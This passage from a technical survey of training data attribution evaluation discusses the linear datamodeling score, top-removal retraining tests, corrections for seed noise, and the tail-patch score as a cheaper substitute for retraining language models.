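The earlier methods in this comparison were TRAK and EK-FAC. They probably did worse partly because the target is the effect in a single training run. TRAK combines several models to smooth out differences between seeds, and even a perfect estimate of the average effect would fall short of 1 if effects in single runs deviate from the average, as K and Søgaard found for the removal of single examples. But MAGIC's near-perfect results show that sums of fixed scores can predict how a neural network responds to small random removals, so the poor results of other methods under the same conditions are not due to a limit on what additive scores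 can predict.

MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single query on CIFAR-10 takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. For thousands of queries, however, MAGIC is slower, because the time TRAK and EK-FAC take hardly grows with the number of queries. MAGIC also requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard processes don't. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and attribute only what happens afterward, but then the scores don't account for the data used in those first steps.

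Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by tracing mixtures of queries back through training instead of one query at a time. Their results also show that a method can have a higher LDS even when its scores are much further from the exact values. One of their methods, MAGE, is designed to reproduce MAGIC's scores as closely as possible overall, while the other, SPELL, is designed to achieve a high LDS. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, MAGE's scores had a relative error of 0.16 and SPELL's had 0.78. Yet with 1% of the data removed, MAGE's LDS was 0.34 and SPELL's was 0.45. The two measures can disagree because queries with large scores dominate the overall error, whereas every query counts equally in the LDS.

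### Redundant data and other joint effects

The most basic objection to the LDS is that training examples don't contribute independently. Suppose two pages are relevant to a question, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the training data includes page $i$ and 0 otherwise. If both pages state the same fact and either is enough for the model to learn it, the model knows the fact when $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$ equals 1. If the pages state different facts and the answer requires both, the expression is $z_1z_2$. A sum of fixed scores cannot represent the product in either case, because the effect of one page depends on whether the other is present.

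Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fit models that include such products, even among many groups of data, without a separate parameter for every combination. They tested these models on a task with 24 groups of training data, in which a network has to carry out three steps in a row, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups that teach the same step are redundant, and groups that teach different steps complement each other. One version, fitted to the results from 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, had a prediction error 89% below that of a linear datamodel.

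They designed that task to contain strong joint effects, so it shows how badly additive scores can fail but not how often they do. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in results on new subsets, and their own predictor explained 67%. Joint effects clearly mattered there, but the linear datamodel, which only adds up fixed contributions, still captured most of what either predictor could.

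Random subsets also rarely test attribution for information that occurs many times. Suppose any one of the ten identical pages about the moon is enough for the model to give the correct diameter. A random half of the data has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of excluding all ten copies. Among 100 subsets, there is only a 9% chance that even one excludes them all. The test would therefore most likely never include the case in which the answer changes, and a method that identified the ten pages as the source would get no credit for it.

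Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, reject the LDS for a similar reason. They want to know which training images taught an image generator a single concept, such as eyeglasses, rather than which ones influenced a whole picture. In their dataset of celebrity portraits, they say, many attributes appear in more than half of the images, so the generator can still produce the concept after half of the data is removed. They mistakenly describe the standard protocol as removing the "top 50% most influential samples", which is a separate test; the LDS uses random subsets. Their objection is stronger for random subsets, because removing a random half would leave many more of the relevant images than removing the half that a good method ranks highest. They also object to the amount of computation, since training one minimally useful text-to-image model takes them about 8 GPU-days and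 training 64 would take more than 500.

For a common concept, the output may barely differ between subsets, and much of the remaining variation is noise. Every method will then have a low LDS, regardless of its quality. The metric may still be useful for other attribution tasks with image generators. When Li, Le and colleagues attributed whole pictures from the generator fine-tuned on paintings, again with half-size subsets, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.18 and DAS, a method made for such generators, reached 0.30.

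The usual defense of the LDS is that most attribution methods already assume additivity. Datamodels assume it explicitly, as do Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Influence functions assume it implicitly, as Park and colleagues note, because they approximate the output as a linear function of the examples' weights. A low LDS means that adding up the scores gives poor predictions, so people shouldn't use those scores to estimate the effect of removing a whole group of documents.

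The defense is weaker for influence functions when the subsets are small. A linear approximation around the full dataset should hold for small changes, but removing half of the data is a large change. Even though MAGIC's scores are exact derivatives, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. The LDS did not fall for the fine-tuned language model, so how large a change the approximation can handle depends on the training process.

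## Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

A random half of the training data almost never omits all ten copies of a page about the moon, but a researcher with a good ranking can remove the copies on purpose. In the *top-removal test*, also called the brittleness test, the researcher ranks the training examples by their attribution scores for one query, removes the k highest, retrains the model with several seeds, and measures how far the output on that query moves. Write $T_k$ for the removed examples. The effect is

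$$\Delta_k(z_q)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_q,\theta(\mathcal{D}\setminus T_k))\big],$$

where the averages run over seeds. For a classifier, f is often the margin between the logit of the correct class and the highest wrong one. A large positive effect means that the removed examples helped the model reach the correct answer. If f is the loss, a successful removal makes it rise, so the sign is reversed.

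Some researchers fix k and average the effect over many queries. This works for any numerical output, including the similarity between a picture and its caption. Others record the smallest k that brings the average margin below zero, at which point the model misclassifies the query. This number is easy to understand ("without these 40 images, the model would have called this cat a dog"), but it also depends on how confident the model was initially. If the model barely gets a query right, removing a few examples may change its answer even if the ranking is poor. The number is therefore comparable between methods only on the same queries.

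### The smallest set that flips a prediction

The flipping form of the test goes back to the datamodels paper, in which Ilyas and colleagues defined the *data support* of a query as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained classifiers misclassify it on average. Finding this set by trial and error is infeasible, since there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. A datamodel narrows the search to one candidate set for each size k. It predicts the output by adding up fixed weights, so the k images whose removal should lower the output most are the k with the highest weights.

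For each query, Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10 images, then the top 20, 40 and so on, retraining each time and recording the average margin. They drew straight lines between the results to estimate where the margin reached zero, then added 20% to be safe. For example, if the margin is 0.6 after 80 removals and −0.2 after 160, the line crosses zero at 140, and adding 20% gives an estimate of 168 images.

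They did this for 300 random test images. About half had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer, and a fifth had fewer than 40. To check the estimates, they trained several more models without the estimated support. In over 90% of cases, these models misclassified the query on average. They also ran the search with rankings from influence functions, TracIn and representation similarity. Even the best of these needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the queries, and retraining confirmed only 60% of the estimates.

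The test also works with scores that take less compute than a datamodel's. When Park and colleagues repeated the procedure with TRAK, scores from 100 models identified fragile predictions about as well as datamodels fitted on 50,000 models.

Flip counts for removed examples aren't comparable with those for mislabeled ones, because labeling a cat picture "dog" trains the model toward the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Ilyas and colleagues found that mislabeling 35 well-chosen images was enough to flip the model's predictions on half of the test images.

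### Removals from CLIP

A CLIP model learns from captioned pictures to represent images and text in a shared space, so that a picture is close to its own caption. Park and colleagues trained such a model on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and chose 100 random image-caption pairs from the validation set as queries. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples that an attribution method ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch ten times.

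Removing the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the cosine similarity between picture and caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbors in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by only 0.11, and removing TracIn's top 400 had no significant effect. The TracIn result shows that losing 400 examples does little harm in itself, so the drop for TRAK must come from which examples were removed.

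One of the queries suggests why the nearest neighbors mattered less. It was a picture of giraffes with a caption that didn't mention giraffes. The nearest neighbors all showed giraffes, while TRAK's top examples had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals", often without a giraffe in the picture. A reader would probably have preferred the giraffes. (Park and colleagues ran a similar removal experiment on a fact-tracing dataset, which comes up later in connection with disagreements between tests.)

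### The SOURCE experiments

Bae and colleagues used the flipping form to compare SOURCE with representation similarity, TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on four classification tasks: small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10, judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and rotated handwritten digits (RotatedMNIST). For each task, they selected 100 test examples that models trained with five different seeds all classified correctly. They tried six values of k for every method and test example, retraining with three seeds for each value. They then reported the share of test examples misclassified on average after at most k removals.

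This takes up to 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 training runs per method. Bae and colleagues avoided some of these runs by starting with the smallest k and stopping once a query flipped. Singla and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, instead search by repeatedly halving the range. This is faster still, but it assumes that a query that flips after 100 removals would also flip after 200. Each retrained model is specific to one query and one method's ranking, so few can be reused, unlike the models trained to compute an LDS.

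Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples flipped the model's prediction on more queries than removing the other methods' top-ranked examples. The advantage was larger on RotatedMNIST, where the model trained in two stages, first on digits at four angles and then on digits at a fifth. Bae and colleagues removed examples only from the first stage. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so SOURCE should do better on this task if its design works as intended.

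### Language models and image generators

Recent removal experiments still use small language models. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, tested a method that heavily compresses each stored training gradient. On GPT-2, it did better than the other compression methods they tried, both on the LDS and when they removed examples and retrained. They also applied it to OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but there they measured how closely the compressed scores reproduced the ranking from uncompressed EK-FAC. A close match shows that little was lost in compression, but the comparison doesn't test whether removing the top-ranked examples would change the output of a 32-billion-parameter model.

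Using too few queries can also weaken a test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) attributes whole sentences that a model generated, whereas much earlier work attributed answers written by people. Retraining without the top-ranked examples raised the loss on the generated sentences. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds examples that matter, but the experiment covers five queries, which is too few to establish a small lead over another method.

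For image generators, researchers compare the images made before and after the removal, because there is no predicted class to flip. Both models must start from the same random noise for the comparison to make sense. In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured both pixel distance and CLIP similarity. They also modified TRAK by replacing the gradient of the training loss with gradients of other quantities, without a theoretical justification. The modified version still beat ordinary TRAK on both the LDS and the removal test, which suggests that a method's theoretical derivation can't replace testing it by retraining.

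### Controls for a fair comparison

Removing any examples changes the model somewhat, so a method's result needs to be compared with the effect of removing k random examples. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) removes the top 2% of the training data for each query in its experiments on image generators, and finds that random removal alone lowers the similarity between pictures generated before and after retraining by about 2 to 3%. A method that lowers it by 4% therefore beats random removal by only about 1 to 2 percentage points. The study reports both the size of the change and how reliably it can be distinguished from random removal, which helps because a few queries may account for a large average.

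For classifiers, random removal from the whole dataset is too weak a control. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 500 cats takes away a tenth of the class and may make every cat harder to recognize. A method could therefore do fairly well just by selecting cat images whenever the query is a cat. For this reason, Bae and colleagues drew their random examples from the query's own class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) goes further and restricts every method to that class, because some methods favor same-class examples more than others do. This removes that advantage, but it also means that methods get no credit for finding helpful images from other classes.

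Language models have no classes of this kind, and a plain text search is the more demanding control. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaced training documents related to particular facts and examined how well models still learned those facts. Documents chosen by BM25, a plain text search method, seemed to matter more than documents chosen by DPR, a neural search method, even when the same number were replaced for each fact. Replacing documents can therefore have a large effect even if they are chosen without any information from the model, so an attribution method should have to beat BM25 as well as chance.

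Methods need to be compared using the same number of removed documents, k, as in *Rewriting History*, because the effect tends to grow with k. In the study of image generators, results on CIFAR-10 improved steadily as the share of removed images rose from 1% to 5%, though the gains seemed to level off after 3%. If one method returns 200 examples and another 400, the comparison mostly measures the difference in number. For text, k passages of equal length are safer than k documents, since one document may be a hundred times longer than another. Equal k also keeps the amount of training equal. With a fixed number of passes over the data, removing 5% of it means 5% fewer training steps, which can raise the loss even if the removed examples were irrelevant.

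This test needs several seeds for the same reason as the other retraining tests, but searching for the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction also makes false flips more likely. Suppose a model gets a query wrong in one run out of ten regardless of which examples were removed, and the researcher counts the query as flipped when at least two of three runs get it wrong. At a single k, this produces a false flip 2.8% of the time. If the search tries six values of k and stops at the first flip, the rate rises to about 16%. Choosing queries that several models get right, as Bae and colleagues did, reduces the problem. Running the same search with randomly chosen removals measures how much of it remains.

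### Scores outside the top k

The test depends only on which examples are in the top k. If k is 100 and the training set has 50,000 examples, two methods with the same top 100 get the same result, however they order those 100 or the other 49,900. *LoRIF* draws a similar contrast between the LDS, which uses all scores, and the tail-patch score, which takes less compute and uses only the top k. The two kinds of test can favor different methods. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over several models, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, but it did best on CIFAR-10 in the removal test. The removal test is more relevant for someone who wants to know which few documents to delete.

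Removing the top-ranked examples also misses harmful ones, which have the lowest scores. Researchers can test these separately by removing the k most negative examples and checking whether the output improves. Ilyas and colleagues included such removals in a broader experiment. For each query, they removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images from the top and bottom of the datamodel's ranking and from the top of three other rankings. On CIFAR-10, the datamodel's predicted effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. Part of this agreement probably arises because larger removals have larger effects and the correlation pools all sizes and queries. The experiment still goes beyond the usual test, in which a method only has to pick the examples, not predict the effect of removing them.

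### Redundant copies and upper bounds

Redundancy can also hide a true cause from this test. A method that ranked all ten identical pages about the moon first would look useless at k = 9 and excellent at k = 10, which is a good reason to report several values of k. A method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would not rank the copies highly, because removing any one of them has almost no effect.

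Ilyas and colleagues came across a related problem with datamodels. For one test image, a datamodel fitted on random tenths of CIFAR-10 gave its highest weights to a set of near-duplicates, which a datamodel fitted on random halves missed. They suspect that smaller subsets bring out the influence of larger groups. The arithmetic for ten copies fits this explanation. A given copy makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about 39% of random tenths but only 0.2% of random halves. (For some other test images, it was the datamodel fitted on halves that found the similar images.)

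When retraining confirms that a search has found a flipping set, the size of that set is an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. A smaller set may exist, especially where examples overlap or work together, because the k examples with the highest individual scores may not be the best k to remove as a group. Failing to flip a query also doesn't prove that the prediction is robust. With only the older rankings, Ilyas and colleagues would have concluded that flipping a fifth of their queries required removing more than 600 examples per query. Datamodels reduced that number to 40, and a better search could reduce it further.

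## How many retraining runs a reliable score needs

Under the original protocol, an LDS takes 100 subsets with five seeds each, or 500 training runs. Based on timings from Park and colleagues, 500 runs on one GPU take about four hours for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, three days for BERT on the question-answering task and six days for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. If each run took a week, 500 consecutive runs would take almost ten years. Researchers can reuse the trained models to evaluate other methods, but a new architecture, dataset or subset fraction requires a new set.

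Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough because the average correlation settles fairly quickly. But it can settle on the wrong value. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates three sources of error: randomness in the retraining runs, randomness in the attribution method, and the limited number of subsets. Each tends to pull the LDS toward zero, and training on more subsets reduces only the last.

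### Training noise lowers the score

Let $F(S)$ be the output after training on subset $S$, averaged over all possible seeds, and let $g(S)$ be the sum of the attribution scores. A single run gives $F(S)$ plus noise that averages zero. Write $\sigma_F^2$ for the variance of $F$ between subsets, which is the signal, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the variance of the noise. The average of $R$ runs, $\bar f_R$, then satisfies

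$$\operatorname{Cov}(g,\bar f_R)=\operatorname{Cov}(g,F),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar f_R)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}.$$

The covariance stays the same because the noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores. But Pearson's correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both quantities, and the noise makes one of them larger. With $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, the measured correlation is

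$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where ρ is the correlation without training noise. Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*.

For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated a median λ of 3.43. For a typical query, a change of seed therefore moves the output more than a change in which half of the data the model sees. A method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score $0.50/\sqrt{4.43}\approx 0.24$ with one seed per subset. The formula gives these values for the three models they studied:

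| Model and data | Median λ | 1 seed | 2 seeds | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

BERT and GPT-2 are probably less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters, whereas ResNet-9 starts from random ones.

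The ratio also depends on how much data each subset leaves out. If effects are additive, leaving out 1% of the data instead of half makes the signal 25 times smaller. That would raise λ for ResNet-9 to about 87, and a true score of 0.50 would be measured as 0.12 even with five seeds. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that the LDS dropped sharply for every method when each subset left out only one example.

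The usual confidence intervals don't reveal the problem, because they come from resampling the subsets and, with many subsets, narrow around the attenuated value. Comparisons between methods on the same bank are safer. For any given query, the noise lowers every method's correlation by the same factor, but this also shrinks the differences between methods. With one seed on CIFAR-10, true correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 become 0.24 and 0.19, which are harder to tell apart. Noisy queries also contribute less to the average, so a method that does best on them could lose its lead.

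### Correcting for the noise

Using more seeds per subset reduces the attenuation, but with a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer subsets. Five hundred runs cover 100 subsets with five seeds each or 25 subsets with twenty each. Even with the best split between seeds and subsets, the error bound that Vary and colleagues derive for simple averaging shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

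Their alternative is to estimate the noise and subtract it, which requires at least two runs per subset:

1. Compute the variance between runs on the same subset, and average it over all subsets. This estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
2. Average the runs for each subset and compute the variance of these averages across subsets.
3. Subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from that variance. The remainder estimates the signal, $\sigma_F^2$.
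4. Compute Pearson's correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

In the CIFAR-10 case with two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, in units of the signal variance, and the uncorrected correlation is 0.30. Subtracting the noise leaves a variance of 1, which raises the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{2.715}$, back to 0.50. Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904. With it, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes four times as many runs instead of eight times as many.

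The LDS uses Spearman's correlation, but the correction applies to Pearson's. If the summed scores and the noise-free outputs are jointly Gaussian, a Pearson correlation of ρ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48.

To test the formula and the correction, Vary and colleagues trained ResNet-9 on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, and BERT and GPT-2 on 400 subsets each with 20 seeds per subset. They have published all 28,000 runs. They set some seeds aside to compute reference scores and estimated the LDS from the rest. Adding subsets improved the uncorrected estimates only up to about the level the formula predicts, but kept improving the corrected ones. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over twenty seeds.

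Someone comparing a new method with published results may prefer the ordinary five-seed score, which still includes the attenuation. Two seeds are enough to estimate that score too, by dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$, with λ estimated from the same runs. Across the three models, this estimate was as accurate as ordinary five-seed averaging and needed 2 to 5 times fewer runs.

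The correction assumes that the seeds are independent of each other and of the randomness in the attribution method. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't meet this assumption because it used the same set of seeds for every subset. A shift that a seed causes equally in all subsets is harmless, and Vary and colleagues remove it. But shared seeds can still make results for different subsets depend on each other, and the proofs of the error bounds don't cover that case.

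The Gaussian assumption fits CIFAR-10 better when more seeds are averaged. It fits BERT less well, and for GPT-2 the fit gets worse with averaging. The imperfect fit has mattered little in practice. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method, ensemble size and seed count, the average gap between the two correlations stayed within 0.006 of the Gaussian formula's prediction.

Very noisy outputs are a more serious limit. As a safeguard, the software keeps the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the measured variance. The score stays too low if, after averaging, the noise variance is still more than three times the signal variance. With a λ of 87, the rough estimate for removing 1% of CIFAR-10, that would happen with fewer than 29 seeds.

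### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores are themselves partly random, because they depend on which trained model the method examines and, in TRAK, on random projections. Panda and colleagues show that the order of the data matters too. The same training example had a high influence score when the model saw it early in training and a much lower one when the model saw it later.

Averaging the scores over several models, known as *ensembling*, can greatly raise the LDS. On the two-class version of CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.096 for TRAK with one model and about 0.5 with 100. Bae and colleagues also found large improvements with ten models, particularly for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE.

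The arithmetic is the same as for training noise. If c is the ratio of attribution noise to signal, averaging over E models gives a correlation proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$. A researcher who has measured the correlation for K models can forecast it for a larger ensemble:

$$\rho_E\approx\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

To estimate c, Vary and colleagues subtract the predictions of one model's scores from those of another, which cancels the signal and leaves the noise. If c is 4 and two models together reach an LDS of 0.20, the forecast for ten models is 0.29, and the limit for an ensemble of any size is 0.35. In their experiments, forecasts from two models came within 0.008 of the measured LDS, except for single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10, whose scores were so noisy that the forecast required five models.

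Correcting for training noise in the retrained outputs makes the evaluation fairer, because that noise comes from the test rather than the attribution method. Noise in the attribution scores should count against the method, since it affects anyone who computes scores from a single model. The LDS of a 100-model ensemble is weak evidence of how well single-model scores predict the outputs of retrained models.

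Large ensembles also add training runs, but they can be built with less training. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.350 with ten checkpoints from each of ten training runs, almost the same as the 0.355 from 100 separate runs. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) creates variants of a trained model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. In three image-classification settings, TRAK scored higher with variants of five models than with 25 separately trained ones. For a model that generates piano music, fine-tuning three small sets of added parameters on top of one base model matched five separate models with 78% less training time.

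### Too few subsets

Even without any noise, Spearman's correlation is biased when it comes from a small number of subsets, because a subset's rank among a few others is only a rough guide to its rank among all possible subsets. For M independent subsets without ties, the expected value is a weighted average of the true Spearman correlation $\rho_s$ and Kendall's tau, τ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\rho_M]=\frac{(M-2)\,\rho_s+3\tau}{M+1}.$$

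Tau is usually closer to zero than the Spearman correlation. If the true Spearman correlation is 0.38 and tau is 0.26, the expected estimate is 0.376 with 100 subsets, 0.369 with 32 and 0.31 with four. This bias is small at ordinary sample sizes, but an LDS averages over many queries, which reduces the random error and not the bias. In the experiments of Vary and colleagues, the bias therefore became the main source of error.

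The remedy is to solve the equation for $\rho_s$ and insert the measured values:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\,\hat\rho_M-3\hat\tau_M}{M-2}.$$

For TRAK on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction estimated the score from all 300 as accurately as 96 without it. With only four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score. Those four subsets took 160 training runs, though, because the output for each was averaged over 40 seeds. The error is also for the mean over 2,000 queries, and four subsets can't show how well a method does on any single query. Vary and colleagues found similar gains in a more ordinary setting with five seeds, for TRAK, EK-FAC and SOURCE on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

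### Comparing scores between papers

Published LDS values come from very different numbers of runs. The last column shows what a true Pearson correlation of 0.50 would become with each seed count if every task were as noisy as ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10:

| Source | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Runs | A true 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.24 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 64 | 3 | 192 | 0.34 |
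| Park and colleagues | 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.39 |
| Bae and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| Bae and colleagues, small regression tasks | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.49 |

A method could therefore appear to improve by half or more from one paper to the next even if its attribution scores did not change. Bae and colleagues used as many seeds as they could because they noticed that the LDS rose with the number of seeds, as the attenuation formula predicts. Dividing each LDS by the factor in the formula would put the values on a common scale, but this requires knowing λ, which varies between models, datasets and subset fractions.

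Ensemble size can distort a comparison just as much. When Pan and colleagues compared DAUNCE with TRAK, they ran TRAK on a single model instead of the ensemble it was designed to use. Their result applies to that single-model setting and can't be compared with the TRAK scores that Park and colleagues report.

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, so MAGIC's LDS needs only one run per subset, but it can't be compared with scores for the average over seeds. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which uses MAGIC to study how models learn arithmetic, warns that its ranking of blocks of training data may not hold for another seed. The standard LDS averages over seeds, but however many are used, it doesn't reward a method for finding the examples that Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe, which mainly change the spread of outputs between runs.

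Reported LDS values for EK-FAC on GPT-2 differ widely. Vary and colleagues measured 0.464 with a ten-model ensemble, five seeds and half-size subsets of WikiText-2. In their work on the data-attribution library *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report 0.257 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText. They used 400 retrained models and 50 queries in a setup that follows Ilyas and Engstrom. Li, Le and colleagues got 0.15 when they trained the model from scratch on the larger WikiText-103. Too many details of the setups vary to tell how much of the gap is due to noise, and no single figure gives EK-FAC's accuracy on GPT-2 in general.

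## Cheaper substitutes for retraining on language models

GPT-2 is small enough to train hundreds of times. The largest model to which Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar has 8 billion parameters, and they trained it on two passes over 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token:

$$6\times(8\times 10^{9})\times(3.2\times 10^{11})\approx 1.5\times 10^{22}.$$

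A single run would take one Nvidia H100 processor almost 15 months at a realistic rate of 400 trillion operations per second. An LDS under the original protocol takes 500 runs on half of the data, or about 300 processor-years. Even 64 runs, which may be enough with the corrections for training noise, would take almost 40 processor-years. Chang and colleagues call such tests "not tractable" for full-scale pretraining, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

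Researchers have therefore tried replacing the retraining with a single training step on the large model, or retraining a smaller model instead.

### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues introduced the *tail-patch score*, which measures what happens when the finished model sees a retrieved passage once more:

1. For each query, take the ten passages that a method ranks highest.
2. Starting from the final checkpoint, take one training step on one of these passages, with the same settings as in pretraining.
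3. Record how much the probability of the correct answer changed.
4. Repeat this for the other nine passages, always from the final checkpoint, and average over passages and queries.

The evaluation used 5,415 factual queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", with the answer "USA". Testing each attribution method on these queries takes about 54,000 training steps. Even if every passage had the maximum length of 2,048 tokens, those steps would need about 1/3,000 of the computation for one pretraining run.

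When the methods searched C4, the web text the model was trained on, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average. Passages chosen by BM25 raised it by 0.83%, and those chosen by Gecko, a neural text-search model, by 0.54%. In a second experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. TrackStar scored 0.90% and BM25 0.41%. Sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact scored only 0.52%, so a method can score higher on this test than the dataset's own reference sentences.

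TrackStar has an advantage here that BM25 lacks. For a small step of size η, the change in the log-probability of the answer is approximately

$$\Delta\log p(z_q)\approx \eta\,\nabla L(z_q)^\top P\,\nabla L(z_m),$$

where P stands for the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient. This is nearly the formula for gradient similarity at the final checkpoint, and TrackStar even rescales its gradients with statistics from the same optimizer. The test therefore partly checks whether a method can compute the quantity that defines the test. It isn't completely circular, though. Dot products of rescaled gradients come closest to the formula, but on C4 they scored only 0.04%. Scaling all gradients to the same length raised this to 1.95%. Chang and colleagues think that the scaling removes noise.

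### Late addition and early removal

The tail-patch score measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it from the start. Suppose the model already gives "3,475 kilometers" a probability of 0.98 as the moon's diameter. No passage can raise that by more than 0.02, so every page about the moon gets a low tail-patch score. Yet if all of those pages had been missing from the start, the model might not know the answer. Pages that helped the model learn early in training how to answer questions about size also get low scores, because showing them again adds little to what the model has already learned.

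A tail-patch step can also overstate a passage's effect, because no further training follows to counteract it. One passage that TrackStar ranked highly for the answer "English" was website boilerplate that repeated "only available in English" many times. A step on such a passage could make the word "English" more probable right away, but in pretraining, the billions of tokens that follow would probably undo most of the effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar point for people who choose training data, which is that the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the ones to show it next.

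The Wikipedia sentences were not taken from the model's training data, so the effect of removing them is not relevant. The tail-patch score is still meaningful for these sentences, but it only measures what the model would learn from them now.

### Does the tail-patch score agree with retraining?

*LoRIF* has the widest comparison, measuring several methods with both the LDS, using 100 half-size subsets, and the tail-patch score. The two scores rose together almost in a straight line, except for representation similarity. *LoRIF* concludes that the tail-patch score can replace the LDS for models that are too large to retrain. The exception weakens that conclusion because representation similarity doesn't use gradients, and gradient methods may do well on both tests for a reason that doesn't apply to other methods. Nobody can check the agreement on the largest models, where the substitute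 is most needed.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* evaluated its method, DABGO, with both a single training step and full retraining. DABGO trains one copy of the model toward a generated text and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how differently the two copies predict them. On a small GPT-2-style model trained on 2 million tokens of old books, one training step on DABGO's top 20 passages changed the probability of the generated text by 471% on average. The average change was 259% for Gecko's top passages, 104% for BM25's, 61% for TrackStar's and 43% for random passages. Retraining from scratch without a method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages (up to 0.6% of the training set) also raised the loss on the generated text most when DABGO chose the passages.

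This is weak support. The experiment used four test samples, though a figure caption mentions four sentences from five queries, which could mean as many as twenty. With four methods in the comparison, the same one would come first in both tests a quarter of the time by chance. The two measures also differ because this version of the tail-patch score takes the absolute value of the change. A passage that makes the text *less* probable therefore counts as a success, whereas in the retraining test a passage counts only if removing it makes the text less probable.

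The same experiments show how much tail-patch results depend on the setup. On a model trained on Wikipedia, with ten passages per query, BM25 scored 57%, while TrackStar scored 8.9%, about the same as random passages. In the original study, TrackStar scored more than twice as high as BM25. The later study attributed whole generated sentences instead of short answers, used a much smaller model and left out TrackStar's adjustment for the type of query. Papers also define the metric differently. Chang and colleagues take ten separate steps and measure probability, while Li, Le and colleagues take one step on a batch of 128 passages and measure log-probability. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

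### Ground truth from smaller models

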